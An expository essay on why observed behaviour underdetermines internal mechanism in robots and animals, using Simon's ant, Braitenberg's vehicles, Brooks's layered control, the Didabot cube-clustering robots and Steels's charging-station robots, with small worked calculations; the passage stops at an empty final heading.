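# Inferring Internal Mechanism from Behaviour in Agents with Parallel Sensorimotor Processes

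## Behaviour, mechanism and the loop between an agent and its world

Biologists, psychologists and engineers often try to infer what goes on inside an animal or machine by watching what it does. This is harder when the agent (an animal, person, robot or piece of software) runs many processes from sensing to movement at once. A fly crossing a room corrects for draughts, keeps itself level and avoids a lampshade within the same half second, but an observer sees a single path. The observer may describe the fly as "heading for the window". The fly may have a mechanism that steers it towards the window, or it may have several mechanisms that each do something else but together, given its body and the room, bring it there.

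*Behaviour* means what an observer sees an agent do over time in a particular environment. *Mechanism* means the parts inside the agent, and their connections, that turn sensing into movement. In *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer says that behaviour is always an interaction between agent and environment, so reducing it to internal mechanism is a category error. He thought this was almost trivially obvious and was surprised by how much confusion about it he found in the literature.

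### The loop in symbols

In the first half of the twentieth century the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described what he called a function-circle. An animal picks out certain stimuli from its surroundings and responds to them, the responses alter the surroundings, and the altered surroundings supply the next stimuli. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, turn the circle into a formal model with four components: the world, the sensors, the agent's internal state and the actuators (whatever moves it). Each step in their model is a probability distribution, which allows for noise. A stripped-down version leaves out noise and memory and splits the agent's inside into *n* sensorimotor processes, each one a path from sensors to motors that runs continuously alongside the others:

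1. *s* = β(*w*). The state of the world, *w*, produces a sensor reading, *s*.
2. *u*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*s*). Each process *i* computes its own output from that reading.
3. *a* = *R*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). A rule of combination, *R*, turns the outputs into one action.
4. *w*′ = α(*w*, *a*). The action changes the state of the world, and the cycle starts again.

Because the action affects the next reading, this is a *closed loop*. An experimenter can make it an *open loop* by setting *s* regardless of what the agent does, for example by fixing an insect in front of a screen and playing it a film.

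In these symbols, behaviour is the path that *w* takes over time, with the agent's own position and posture counted as part of the world. Mechanism is the set of *g*ᵢ together with *R*. The path also depends on α and β, which reflect the friction of the floor, the weight of the legs and the position of the eyes. The same mechanism in a heavier body therefore produces different behaviour.

The observer and the agent also have different access to the world, since the observer sees *w* and the agent's processes receive only *s*. Ay and Löhr make this precise by grouping together world states that an observer can tell apart but the agent's sensors and actuators cannot. The resulting classes make up the agent's own world, which Uexküll called its *Umwelt*. For example, someone who reports that a robot "avoids the red chair" is using two distinctions, red and chair, that a robot with only a distance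 sensor cannot make.

The symbol *R* leaves out much of the detail. Suppose a wheeled robot has one process that steers towards a target and another that steers away from obstacles. At some moment the first outputs "ten degrees left" and the second "thirty degrees right". Under *parallel combination*, the robot adds or blends the outputs without choosing one. If it adds them, it turns twenty degrees right. Under *arbitration*, also called action selection, one process controls the motors while the robot blocks the others. If obstacle avoidance has priority, the robot turns thirty degrees right. Both processes may be computing the whole time in either case, because arbitration only needs to stop an output from reaching the motors.

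Both rules can be written as a weighted sum, *a* = *k*₁*u*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *a* is the action. The sum is plain addition when every weight is 1, and arbitration when the sensor reading determines which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Many designs lie in between, with weights that change with the situation, so whether an agent "selects" can be a matter of degree. Increasing a weight has the same effect as increasing the process's *gain*, which is how strongly it responds to a given input. The two robots can't be told apart in an empty room, because the obstacle process outputs zero and both turn ten degrees left. Only sensor readings on which the processes disagree can distinguish the rules, and a passive observer might wait a long time for one.

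### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon's ant is the best-known illustration of how much the environment contributes to behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon draws its path as a series of irregular, angular segments that drift generally towards home, and imagines showing the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for a skier's slalom, a sloop's course upwind or a student's search for a proof in geometry. On his account, the ant has only a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it meets it, so the complexity of the path comes from the surface of the beach.

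In retelling the story, Pfeifer suggests that the ant may turn right when its left obstacle sensor is active and left when its right one is active. An ant following this rule would not need to store its trajectory.

Simon states the simplicity of the ant as an empirical hypothesis. One would test it by giving a model a few simple properties and checking whether it accounts for the ant's behaviour on that beach and on similar ones. The chapter reports no such test on ants. The example shows only that simple rules can produce a complicated path, and an ant with an elaborate navigation system might leave the same track.

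Simon remarks that another small creature with its home in the same spot might well follow a very similar path. More generally, to the extent that a creature adapts well to its surroundings, its behaviour reflects those surroundings and its goals, and reveals only a few limiting properties of what is inside. Mechanism is therefore harder to infer from behaviour the better the agent is adapted.

### Fear and aggression from two wires

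The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg took the designer's point of view in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984). His vehicles are thought experiments, but Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of the book that people had built some extremely similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

Vehicle 2 has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Each sensor is wired to one motor, which runs faster when the sensor gets more light. In vehicle 2a each sensor connects to the motor on its own side, and in 2b to the motor on the opposite side. When a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light than the right. In 2a this makes the left wheel turn faster than the right, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as both readings fall. In 2b the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings left and speeds up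 as it approaches the lamp, until it hits it.

Braitenberg then invites the reader to watch the pair as if they were animals. Notes from the University of Sussex quote him calling 2a a "coward", because it is restless near a source and escapes from it, and 2b "aggressive, obviously", because it charges "as if it wanted to destroy" the source. But the reader has just seen that each wire in 2a only makes a wheel turn faster in brighter light. The vehicle flees the lamp because its two wheels share a chassis and every turn changes what the sensors pick up next. This is *emergent behaviour*, which arises from several parts, the body and the environment together, with no single internal part dedicated to it. Pfeifer's favourite example is a group of robots that gather cubes into piles, though all they do is avoid obstacles.

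Braitenberg's next two vehicles, 3a and 3b, have wires of the opposite sign, so more light slows the motor. The review *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* (2020) describes all four wirings.

| Vehicle | Wires | More light makes the motor | What an observer sees | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight | faster | turns away, slows as it leaves | coward |
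| 2b | crossed | faster | turns towards the light, speeds up, hits it | aggressive |
| 3a | straight | slower | turns towards the light, slows, stops near it | love |
| 3b | crossed | slower | turns away, speeds up as it leaves | explorer |

Two different wirings approach the light and two avoid it. Suppose the sensor readings are *s*ₗ and *s*ᵣ, each motor's speed changes by *k* per unit of light, and the wheels are a distance *d* apart. A vehicle turns left at a rate equal to the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's, divided by *d*. For 2b that is *k*(*s*ₗ − *s*ᵣ)/*d*. For 3a, whose motors run at some speed *v*₀ in the dark and lose *k* per unit of light, it is [(*v*₀ − *ks*ᵣ) − (*v*₀ − *ks*ₗ)]/*d*, which simplifies to the same expression. An observer who noted only how sharply each vehicle turned for a given pair of readings could not tell 2b's "aggression" from 3a's "love". Noting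 forward speed as well would distinguish them within seconds, since 2b accelerates towards the lamp and 3a brakes.

The review describes a 2010 study in which Gomez-Marin and colleagues used both of the wirings that produce approach to model a single species, the fruit fly. They gave model larvae straight connections that slow movement, and model adults crossed connections that speed it up. The model larva slowed down and stopped where the odour was strong, as real larvae do. The model adult overshot the source and spiralled round it, rather like a flying fly. This likeness supports the models, but it does not establish that a fly's nervous system has crossed wires.

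### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

Braitenberg called that reason the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Inventing a machine that does something interesting is easy because the inventor deduces consequences from known parts. Guessing a machine's structure from what it does is hard because the observer has to search backwards through all the structures that might have produced that behaviour. He gives two further grounds in a passage reproduced on a Swarthmore College course page, *Cogs1 Spring 2007* (2007). The logical ground is that many different mechanisms always share the same behaviour, so even in theory an observer cannot determine the hidden one exactly without opening the box. The psychological ground is that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

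These grounds differ in strength. The first is sound if any mechanism is allowed as a candidate, since one can always add an internal part that never affects the motors. But it doesn't establish how much an observer can rule out, and vehicles 2b and 3a show that measuring one more quantity sometimes rules out a lot. The second is a testable claim about human observers. The Swarthmore course had students try to test it by asking three people to watch the vehicles.

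Access to an agent's internal parts helps researchers infer its mechanism, but it may not settle the question, because they still have to work out which facts about the parts matter. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, a 2009 perspective article, describes a Lego version of vehicle 2, with two ultrasonic "eyes" that sent signals to a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. The robot had to avoid stationary obstacles. The researchers knew how the system worked and had practically unlimited access to all the relevant information. Even so, the article reports that reverse engineering could lead to a "perfectly valid but wrong" account of the design principle.

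### Brooks's layers and Pfeifer's principle

Roboticists adopted parallel processes for practical reasons. In the early 1980s, a mobile robot's control system was usually a chain that ran from sensing through building a model of the world and planning to execution and motor control, and the robot could not move until every link existed. Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, instead divided the problem by what the robot should visibly do. Level 0 was to avoid contact with objects, level 1 was to wander about without hitting things, level 2 was to head for distant places that looked reachable, and the higher levels extended to reasoning about how objects behave. The designer builds a complete control layer for level 0, debugs it and never alters it again. The layer for level 1 goes on top and can read the lower layer's data, suppress signals inside that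 layer and substitute its own, while the lower layer keeps running.

Such a robot has no single part for collision-free wandering, because the level 1 layer manages this only with the help of level 0, but an observer who watched it might well credit it with one. The robot also both blends its processes and selects among them. The blending is parallel combination inside the avoidance module, which treats every point that the sonar detects as a repelling force that weakens with the square of the distance, treats the intended heading as an attracting force, and adds the forces up. The selection happens by arbitration between layers, where the higher signal replaces the lower one.

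Some years later, in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks described the 1986 scheme as arbitration by almost fixed priorities among behaviours that were "all active at all times". By "behaviours" he meant modules inside the robot. Many roboticists use the word this way, but it is misleading because it assumes that whatever we see the robot do has a matching module. Brooks also conceded that he had no analytic tools for predicting the conflicts and other unexpected interactions that would arise when a designer combines modules. So although building a mechanism may be easier than inferring one from behaviour, the designer can still be surprised by what it does.

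Pfeifer generalised the scheme into a principle of *parallel, loosely coupled processes*, which holds that intelligence emerges from many processes that run asynchronously, mostly close to the sensors and motors, with little or no central control. He also called it the "anti-homunculus" principle, a homunculus being the imaginary little person in the head who makes the decisions. *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (Pfeifer and Bongard, 2007) contrasts loose coupling with a hierarchical program, in which a master routine calls a subroutine for perception and waits for it to finish before moving on to planning and action. Loosely coupled processes do not wait for one another like this, and much of their coordination runs through the body and the world. When a walking insect lifts one leg, the load on all the others changes at once because of the insect's weight, and sensors in the leg joints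 register the change, so the leg controllers need no central signal. "Loose" describes only the link through the nervous system, and Pfeifer and Bongard note that a shoulder and an elbow are very tightly coupled mechanically.

The 2020 review of Braitenberg vehicles uses a standard biological definition of behaviour as the "internally coordinated responses" of whole organisms to stimuli. If the ground does part of the coordinating, whether coordination is internal should be tested by experiment rather than assumed in the definition.

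The principle is advice to designers and a conjecture about minds, but it is not evidence that any particular animal works this way. Pfeifer and Bongard say it is still debated whether such architectures can reach high-level intelligence, and not all their examples are purely of this kind. They describe Kismet, an MIT robot head that strikes people as socially skilled, as essentially a set of simple reflexes running in parallel (follow slow-moving objects, turn towards loud noises, look elsewhere after a while), but add that a sophisticated model of emotion underlies its facial expressions.

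### Three things to recover

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence fits more than one mechanism. How serious it is depends on what one hopes to recover, and people who disagree about whether behaviour reveals mechanism are often trying to recover different things.

The least ambitious target of inference is the input-output rule, the function *G*(*s*) = *R*(*g*₁(*s*), …, *g*ₙ(*s*)) that gives the action for each sensor reading. In principle, an experimenter can tabulate this function, but in a closed loop the agent's own movements determine which readings it receives. Vehicle 2a leaves bright places, so a record of its movements may contain very little about its response to strong light, and two vehicles that differ only in that response could leave the same record. Opening the loop solves this problem because the experimenter can then supply the missing readings.

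Even a complete table of *G* does not determine how the robot is divided into processes. Suppose the robot adds the outputs of two processes, so that *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂. For any function *h*, the pair *g*₁ + *h* and *g*₂ − *h* gives the same actions, and so does a single process that computes *G*. Observing the intact robot cannot distinguish these three designs, but an *ablation*, which removes or silences a part to see what changes, can. Removing the first process leaves *g*₂ in the first design, *g*₂ − *h* in the second, and nothing in the third.

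Different physical parts, such as a length of wire, a chip or a few hundred neurons, could all compute the same *g*₁. Simon left this open because the microscopic details of an ant may be largely irrelevant to how it behaves towards the outside world, and he is probably right if the aim is to predict its route across a beach. But a neuroscientist who wants to know which cells carry the signal from eye to leg will need to record from the cells or silence them. The claim that behaviour cannot reveal mechanism is close to true of the physical parts and often true of the division into processes. It is much weaker for the input-output rule, and there are proofs that, under stated conditions, behaviour determines something about what is inside.

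## Robots that pile up cubes while only avoiding obstacles

When a robot's builders have published its program, anyone can use it to check a guess about the robot's mechanism made from its behaviour. In the 1990s, the engineer Marinus Maris and the ethologist René te Boekhorst built a set of small wheeled robots called Didabots at the University of Zurich. They are better known as the "Swiss robots", a joking reference to Swiss tidiness. *Exploiting physical constraints* (1996) describes the experiments.

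Pfeifer and Bongard describe an experiment in which a few robots were let loose among foam cubes scattered at random over a square, walled arena. The program drives each robot straight ahead and, when a sensor on one side is stimulated, turns it towards the other side. Three or four robots eventually shuffle most of the cubes into two or three clusters and leave a few against the walls. People who watch this often say that the robots are cleaning up or trying to form clusters, though the program contains no such goal.

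Each infrared sensor sends out a signal and measures its reflection, which is stronger the closer the object is. Pfeifer and Bongard describe two sensors, at the front left and front right, while Song, Kim and Shell, in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, list six in a comparison of such experiments. The robots probably carried six and the program read only two, since Pfeifer, writing while the 1996 paper was still under submission, says that the Didabots "only use" the front-left and front-right sensors.

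### How a cube ends up beside another

The sensors respond to objects within about 20 centimetres, and they sit further apart than a cube is wide. A cube that the robot meets head-on falls between them, so neither sensor registers a reflection. The robot drives on, pushing the cube until it slips off to one side or a second cube comes within range of either sensor. If it detects a second cube, the robot turns away and leaves the first one next to it. Two cubes together make a larger obstacle than one, so another robot is more likely to leave a third cube there.

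A simplified geometry shows how much depends on the spacing. Suppose both sensors point straight ahead, a distance *D* apart, and a cube of width *c* lies square to the robot with its centre a distance *x* to one side of the robot's midline. The cube extends from *x* − *c*/2 to *x* + *c*/2, and the sensors are at −*D*/2 and *D*/2. Both sensors miss the cube only if

|*x*| < (*D* − *c*)/2.

The robot pushes a cube whose centre falls in this strip, which is *D* − *c* wide. If the cube is wider than the gap between the sensors, the strip disappears and the robot never pushes a cube. Two cubes side by side are 2*c* wide, so their strip is only *D* − 2*c* wide, and it disappears once each cube is more than half as wide as the gap. A robot can still push such a pair from the end, where it is only one cube wide, so small clusters sometimes break up. Large clusters are wide on most sides, so they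 are harder to break up.

This is an example of *stigmergy*, a term from termite research for the way lasting traces of earlier behaviour influence later behaviour. The cubes one robot leaves behind change what the next robot senses, so no robot needs to remember where it left a cube or communicate with the others.

Whether such a process ends in one cluster depends on how quickly clusters of each size gain and lose objects. Song and colleagues use a theory in which *g*(*n*) is the number of removals from clusters of size *n* divided by the number of deposits on them. If *g*(*n*) falls steadily as *n* grows, large clusters grow at the expense of small ones, and a single cluster should eventually remain. They measured this ratio in their own robots and found that it fell as expected in all but one of the robot combinations they tried.

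Pfeifer and Bongard show the importance of the Didabots' body by moving the front-left sensor towards the middle of the front. A cube straight ahead now stimulates the sensor, so the robot turns away instead of pushing the cube. The clustering stops, although the program and the arena are the same.

The number of robots may matter as well. Pfeifer and Bongard say that in theory a lone robot would do exactly what several do, only much more slowly. In practice, they add, robots often get stuck, and a lone robot then stays stuck and leaves the arena cluttered. If there are other robots, one of them eventually bumps into the trapped robot and frees it. But in a crowded arena each robot should also spend more of its time turning, because it turns away from other robots just as it does from cubes and walls.

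### What an observer could work out

Someone who didn't know the program might consider at least three explanations: the robots detect cubes and bring them together, they sort them, or they only turn away from whatever stimulates a sensor. The first is a reasonable guess, because such robots exist. *Swarm Clustering System with Local Image Processing and Communication* (Du, 2003) describes robots programmed to gather scattered cubes in a walled area. They find the cubes with an on-board camera and communicate with one another to settle on a common place for the heap sooner. They produce much the same result as the Didabots, but their program has a separate routine for pushing cubes.

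The explanations predict different things when the experimenter changes the set-up.

| Change | Robots seek cubes | Robots sort cubes | Robots only turn away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes wider than the gap between the sensors | Piling continues if the robots can still push them | Piling continues, with each kind in its own heap | Piling stops |
| One sensor moved so that it detects a cube straight ahead | Piling continues, perhaps faster | Piling continues, with each kind in its own heap | Piling stops |
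| One robot instead of several | One heap, but later | One heap of each kind, but later | Slower piling, which ends if the robot gets stuck |

Changing the number of robots is a poor test of the three explanations. Cube-seeking robots can also get stuck or get in each other's way, so a lone robot's failure to finish is only weak evidence against any of them.

Moving the sensor is more informative. The moved sensor gives the robot more information about the cube ahead, and the robot responds by steering away from it. This counts heavily against cube-seeking, because a robot that was looking for cubes should do at least as well when it can detect them better. The failure alone would not rule out seeking, since a cube-seeking program might also fail if it relied on the sensor being in its old place.

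Holland and Melhuish, in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*, define *clustering* as gathering one class of objects into a continuous area that is a small fraction of the space available. Sorting requires two or more classes. In *patch sorting*, for example, each class forms its own cluster, outside the others. An arena with only one kind of cube therefore cannot reveal sorting. An experimenter could give the Didabots cubes in two colours that reflect infrared equally well. If the robots follow the turn-away rule, the heaps should be mixed. Cubes of two sizes would be a more interesting test. If the large cubes were wider than the sensor gap, the robots would never push them, and small cubes would collect against them as they would against a wall. An observer could easily mistake the result for a deliberate arrangement.

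Even real sorting would not show that a robot had a plan. Holland and Melhuish built robots that sorted two types of Frisbee using a few simple rules, without memory or any sense of where they were in the arena. *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* describes even simpler robots. Each one detects only whether something is in its line of sight. It can't measure distance, store earlier readings or do arithmetic, yet a group of them can gather objects. This works even when they cannot tell objects from other robots, although they do much better when they can. So heaps of cubes could come from robots with a camera and a pushing routine, a pair of widely spaced sensors, or a single line-of-sight sensor. An observer has to change the conditions to find out which.

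The cubes along the walls are also a clue to the robots' mechanism. According to Song and colleagues, the 1996 paper counted cubes pushed against a wall as "lost", which makes sense if the task is to make heaps. Under the turn-away rule, these cubes are not failures, because a wall reflects infrared like any other obstacle.

Song and colleagues had the same problem with five disc-shaped robots and 20 square boxes. Their basic robot drives straight until something presses its bumper, then makes a random turn. One box is too light to press the bumper, but two or more together are heavy enough, so the robot pushes single boxes and leaves them when they meet others. In all three 90-minute trials, most of the clusters formed along the boundary, because a wall stops a box just as a large cluster would.

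They then added one infrared sensor to the side of each robot and programmed two new ways of moving. Both make the robot follow a wall and strike the corner of a box to pry it loose. Robots using one program ("twisters") then head into the open, while those using the other ("diggers") stay near the wall. A group of two twisters and three diggers formed a large central cluster in all three trials. The robots have no sensor that could tell them where the centre of the arena is, although an observer might naturally conclude that they prefer it.

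### The frame-of-reference problem

Pfeifer and Bongard use the Swiss robots to introduce what they call the *frame-of-reference problem*, which is that people who study an agent have to keep track of whose point of view a description takes and what it describes. They divide the problem into three issues: perspectives, behaviour versus mechanism, and complexity.

The perspectives issue is the difference between the observer's world and the agent's own, its *Umwelt*. The observer sees cubes, walls and other robots, while the robot has only stimulation on its left and right. Pfeifer and Bongard give another example from a 1999 science fair in Zurich, where Hanspeter Kunz showed about six robots moving as a flock. Each was meant to keep clear of its neighbours, match their velocity and move towards where they were most densely packed. Kunz had put brightly coloured tape on the robots to help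 them recognise one another through their low-resolution cameras. The flock held together in the laboratory and in the empty arena the night before the fair. At the fair, some robots left the flock and headed for the edge of the arena, because many of the children watching wore clothes in the same bright colours.

Kunz knew what he had programmed, but an outsider could have learned a good deal about the program from this failure. "Follows other robots" and "follows bright colours" predicted the same movements as long as robots were the only brightly coloured things in view, but different movements once the children brought other bright colours into view.

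Pfeifer's charge of a category error, the philosophers' term for treating one kind of thing as another, concerns the difference between behaviour and mechanism. He and Bongard make the same point when they say that nobody can predict the robot's behaviour from its control program without knowing its body and surroundings. Moving the sensor shows they are right, because the same program produced heaps in one body but not in another.

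The restated claim, however, is about missing information, which a researcher can supply. Someone who knows the program, the spacing of the sensors, the size and weight of the cubes and the layout of the arena can predict what the robots will do. Pfeifer himself is highly confident that one or two clusters will form with the proportions used in the experiment, although he can't say exactly where. Apart from noise, *g*ᵢ, *R*, α, β and the starting positions determine the path of *w*.

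The category-error argument supports only a narrower point, that heap-making is not a component one could find by opening up a Didabot. That is a good reason not to look for one, but behaviour is still evidence about the program, because an observer who knows the body and the arena can use it to rule out some programs.

Pfeifer and Bongard's other example is Puppy, a four-legged robot that the engineer Fumiya Iida built in the same laboratory. Puppy has 12 joints, springs between the upper and lower parts of its legs, and pressure sensors in its feet. The controller only swings the shoulders and hips back and forth. On the floor, Puppy scrabbles for a few swings, then settles into a fairly smooth run. The run depends on the springs, body shape, friction and gravity as well as the controller. This supports the claim that the controller is insufficient to explain the behaviour, but as with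 the Swiss robots, the whole system might still explain it.

The complexity issue is that behaviour which looks complex can come from a very simple program, as with Simon's ant and Braitenberg's vehicles. Pfeifer and Bongard add that the reverse also happens. Moving one's hand in a straight line looks simpler than swinging it round the body, but it takes much more neural control. The complexity issue therefore doesn't justify always looking for a simple mechanism, because how complicated a behaviour looks is a poor guide to how complicated its mechanism is.

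### Are the robots cleaning up?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the Swiss robots at a workshop in Switzerland in 1995. Pfeifer and Bongard quote him as saying, "These robots are cleaning up but that's not what they think they are doing!" Dennett accepted the description but denied that anything inside the robots corresponded to it. Pfeifer largely agrees. He accepts "cleaning up" as long as people remember that it is an observer's description of the behaviour. He is less happy with "trying to get the cubes into clusters", because "trying" attributes an intention to the robots.

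There is a good case for keeping the description of the robots as cleaning up. The heaps are real, and anyone can count them. Someone who knows only that the robots clean up can predict that they will gather most of the cubes again if the cubes are scattered in a different pattern. The turn-away rule doesn't mention heaps, so someone who had read only the program could easily miss this regularity. Pfeifer points out that a designer can also use the effect to make a cleaning robot without programming in any representation of cleaning.

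"Cleaning up" normally implies more than this. We expect a person who is cleaning up to cope with slightly larger boxes, fetch the ones by the wall and stop when the floor is clear. The turn-away rule gives no reason to expect any of this from a Didabot. It cannot push a cube wider than its sensor gap, it treats a wall like any other obstacle, and its program cannot detect that the job is finished. Describing the robot as cleaning up predicts its behaviour with new arrangements of the same cubes in the same arena, but it is a mistake to use that description to predict what will happen with different cubes, or to infer that the robot contains a goal.

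The phrase "avoiding obstacles" is open to the same objection. Pfeifer says the robots were programmed to do this, but in the later book he and Bongard say the robots are not even avoiding obstacles, since only an observer would call it that. The subtitle of the 1996 paper refers to heap formation through "behavioral error", but pushing a cube is an error only if the robot is supposed to avoid it. On a strict view, one may say only that a robot turns when a sensor reading rises.

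That seems stricter than necessary. "Avoiding obstacles" is much closer to the program than "cleaning up", because it still predicts the robot's movements when the cubes are too wide to push or when there are no cubes. Some descriptions of purpose are better guides to mechanism than others, and we can compare them by how well they still predict behaviour after various changes to the robot's body and surroundings.

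Pfeifer and Bongard ask whether the Didabots cooperate when one knocks another free. They allow the word, but say that the cooperation is in the heads of the observers. The rescue itself is real, since the trapped robot does get free. They also offer a more useful criterion: agents definitely cooperate if they observe one another and act on what they observe. An experimenter could test for this by replacing all but one of the robots with motorised boxes that wander about and bump into things. If the remaining robot got free just as often, its rescues would require only something that moves.

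## Robots that find their charger with every process running at once

A single rule controls a Didabot's wheels. Around 1990, Luc Steels, an artificial-intelligence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist, began to build robots in which several processes act on the same two motors all the time. They started from Elmer and Elsie, two electronic tortoises that the cyberneticist Grey Walter had built in 1949. The tortoises could steer towards a light, avoid obstacles and park in a hutch to recharge.

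The Brussels robots had Lego bodies and operated in an arena with a charging station. A light on top of the station made it visible from a distance. The arena also held boxes containing lamps that drew on the same energy supply as the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, which left more energy for charging, but the lamp slowly brightened again.

Steels, in *Intelligence with Representation*, lists five processes. Like Brooks, he calls them "behaviors".

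| Process | What it senses | What it does to the motor speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Forward movement | Wheel speed | Brings the speed back towards a default |
| Touch avoidance | Bumper switches | Pulls the speed down sharply, more on one wheel than the other, so the robot backs off and turns |
| Infrared avoidance | Reflected infrared | Turns the robot away from nearby objects |
| Light orientation | Left and right light sensors | Turns the robot towards the brighter side |
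| Charging | Contact with the station | Cancels forward movement while current flows |

Steels's earlier paper, *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, explains how the program combines the processes. At the start of each cycle, the program freezes all readings and speeds. Each process then calculates an amount to add to each motor's speed, and at the end of the cycle the program sums these amounts and sends the result to the motors. If *v* is a motor's current speed and *u*ᵢ is what process *i* adds, the new speed is *v* + *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ. Unlike the layers in Brooks's robots, the processes may not block one another. The robot has a single main processor, so it executes the processes one after another, but the order doesn't matter because they all read the same frozen values.

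Light orientation combines two of Braitenberg's vehicles. More light on the left speeds up the right motor, as in vehicle 2b, and slows the left motor, as in vehicle 3a. The two changes turn the robot left, and if they are equal, its forward speed doesn't change.

### Parking and pushing

The robot parks itself in the charging station, although none of its five processes is specifically for parking. Forward movement and light orientation bring it to the station, but the light is too diffuse to guide it into the gap, so the robot usually hits the side. Touch avoidance backs it off, light orientation brings it in again, and after one or two attempts it slides into place. Each bump also turns the robot, which presumably helps by changing the angle of the next approach. Someone watching might think the robot was searching for the entrance. Steels says that his team could have programmed parking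 explicitly, but the robot parked reliably without it.

The robot's departure is just as easy to misread. In the 1994 version, the charging process opposes forward movement more strongly when more energy is flowing in. A nearly full battery draws less current, so forward movement gradually wins out and the robot leaves the station. The robot also leaves with a half-empty battery if the lamps have taken most of the energy, because this too reduces the inflow. An observer who concluded that the robot leaves because its battery is full would therefore have the wrong mechanism, even though the battery is full on most departures. Cutting the station's current while the battery was low would reveal the mistake, because the robot would still leave.

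To push the boxes, the robot orients to light, moves forward and avoids touch. The lamp attracts the robot, the robot hits the box and backs off, and the lamp attracts it again. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem*, a page about the project, points out that nobody programmed the number of bumps. The robot keeps bumping the box until the lamp dims, so it bumps a strong lamp more often than a weak one.

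A simplified calculation shows what causes the rhythm. Suppose light orientation keeps the robot facing the box, so only its speed *v* matters. At each step, the forward process adds 0.5(10 − *v*) to *v*, and contact with the box subtracts 15. The robot starts in contact with the box at a speed of 10.

| Step | Speed before | Forward process adds | Contact adds | New speed | Distance from box afterwards |
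|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −15 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 (contact) |
| 4 | 6.25 | 1.875 | −15 | −6.875 | 6.875 |

The robot keeps hitting the box about every third step, retreating, slowing and returning between contacts. The program contains no routine for pushing or retreating, and it doesn't specify the three-step interval, which follows from the gains. A robot that stays beside the box has an average speed of about zero, and at that average the forward process adds 5 per step. Each contact subtracts 15, so one contact every three steps cancels this exactly.

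An observer can also test the calculation by raising the default speed from 10 to 15. The forward process should then add an average of 7.5 per step, and the contacts should settle at one every two steps. A stored routine of backing off and charging again would keep the same timing, unless its designer had made the timing depend on speed. When the lamp dims, light orientation no longer corrects the turn that comes with each bump, and the robot wanders off.

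### Changing the gain without choosing an action

A robot that responded equally to the station and the boxes at all times would waste energy on whichever it didn't need. Steels dealt with this by giving the station a blue light and the boxes yellow ones, with a separate light-orientation process for each colour. An internal variable, which he calls a motivation, multiplies the output of each process. The turn towards blue light is proportional to

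*m*(*s*ₗ − *s*ᵣ),

where *s*ₗ and *s*ᵣ are the left and right blue readings and *m* is the robot's energy debt, which rises as the battery drains. The multiplier for yellow light rises when the robot is short of energy and the station has little to give, and falls as the robot dims the lamps.

When the battery is full, *m* is close to zero. The blue process still runs but has almost no effect on the wheels, so the robot looks as if it has chosen to ignore the station. As the battery drains, the effect of the blue process gradually grows. Suppose a blue lamp stands 30 degrees to the left and an equally bright yellow lamp 30 degrees to the right, and each lamp's pull is its gain times the sine of the angle between it and the robot's heading. The robot settles on the heading at which the two pulls cancel. With equal gains it goes straight ahead. With gains of 3 to 1 in favour of blue it heads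 16 degrees left, and with gains of 9 to 1 it heads 25 degrees left. The heading moves closer to the blue lamp as the gain ratio rises, without the robot ever choosing between the lamps.

Steels preferred running every process at once to selecting one action at a time because it keeps the robot opportunistic. A robot on its way to the station may still push a box that it happens to pass. The later paper also describes motivations as controlling when behaviours "become active" and as making the system hierarchical. That description is closer to selection than the claim that every process runs all the time. The two are compatible only because a process with a gain of nearly zero is effectively off.

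### Two identical robots, one working twice as hard

The Brussels team also gave each robot an adjustable work parameter, which set how strongly it responded to the boxes. A robot lowered this parameter slightly if its battery was full and the station still had energy left, and raised it if the station ran short. Steels expected two robots sharing an arena to end up with equal workloads. Sometimes they did, but at other times one robot did twice as much work as the other, even though both had started with the same hardware and software. In an essay for Cabinet magazine, he describes the harder-working robot as on the verge of collapse, while its partner roamed about and only occasionally pushed a box.

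His explanation is a positive feedback loop. Suppose each robot needs 10 units of work from its partner to recharge fully, and raises its own work by half of any shortage or lowers it by half of any surplus. By chance, robot A does 9 units while B does 10. B finds a shortage of 1 and raises its work to 10.5, so A finds a surplus of 0.5 and drops to 8.75. B then rises to 11.125 and A falls to about 8.2. In two rounds the gap has grown from 1 unit to nearly 3.

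In this simple version any difference grows, so equal shares could never last. Steels says that equal shares were also stable, so something in the real arena must have kept small differences from growing. Perhaps the robots could not detect a slight surplus or shortage. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, a piece for the Ars Electronica festival, Steels (1995) had already reported more generally that social diversity arises among identical robots when they are coupled through a shared charging station.

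The two robots had the same program, but by the end their work parameters had moved apart. An observer who saw only the final state might mistake this for a difference in programs. Resetting both parameters and running the pair again many times would help show why they diverged. If the same robot ended up idle almost every time, that would be a reason to look for a difference in its construction. If each robot ended up idle about equally often, the pair's history would be enough to explain the difference.

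Steels also reports that people who did not know how the robots were designed thought they were cooperating. The robots were not explicitly programmed to cooperate, and each would benefit when the other dimmed the lamps even if neither could detect the other.

### Telling adding from switching

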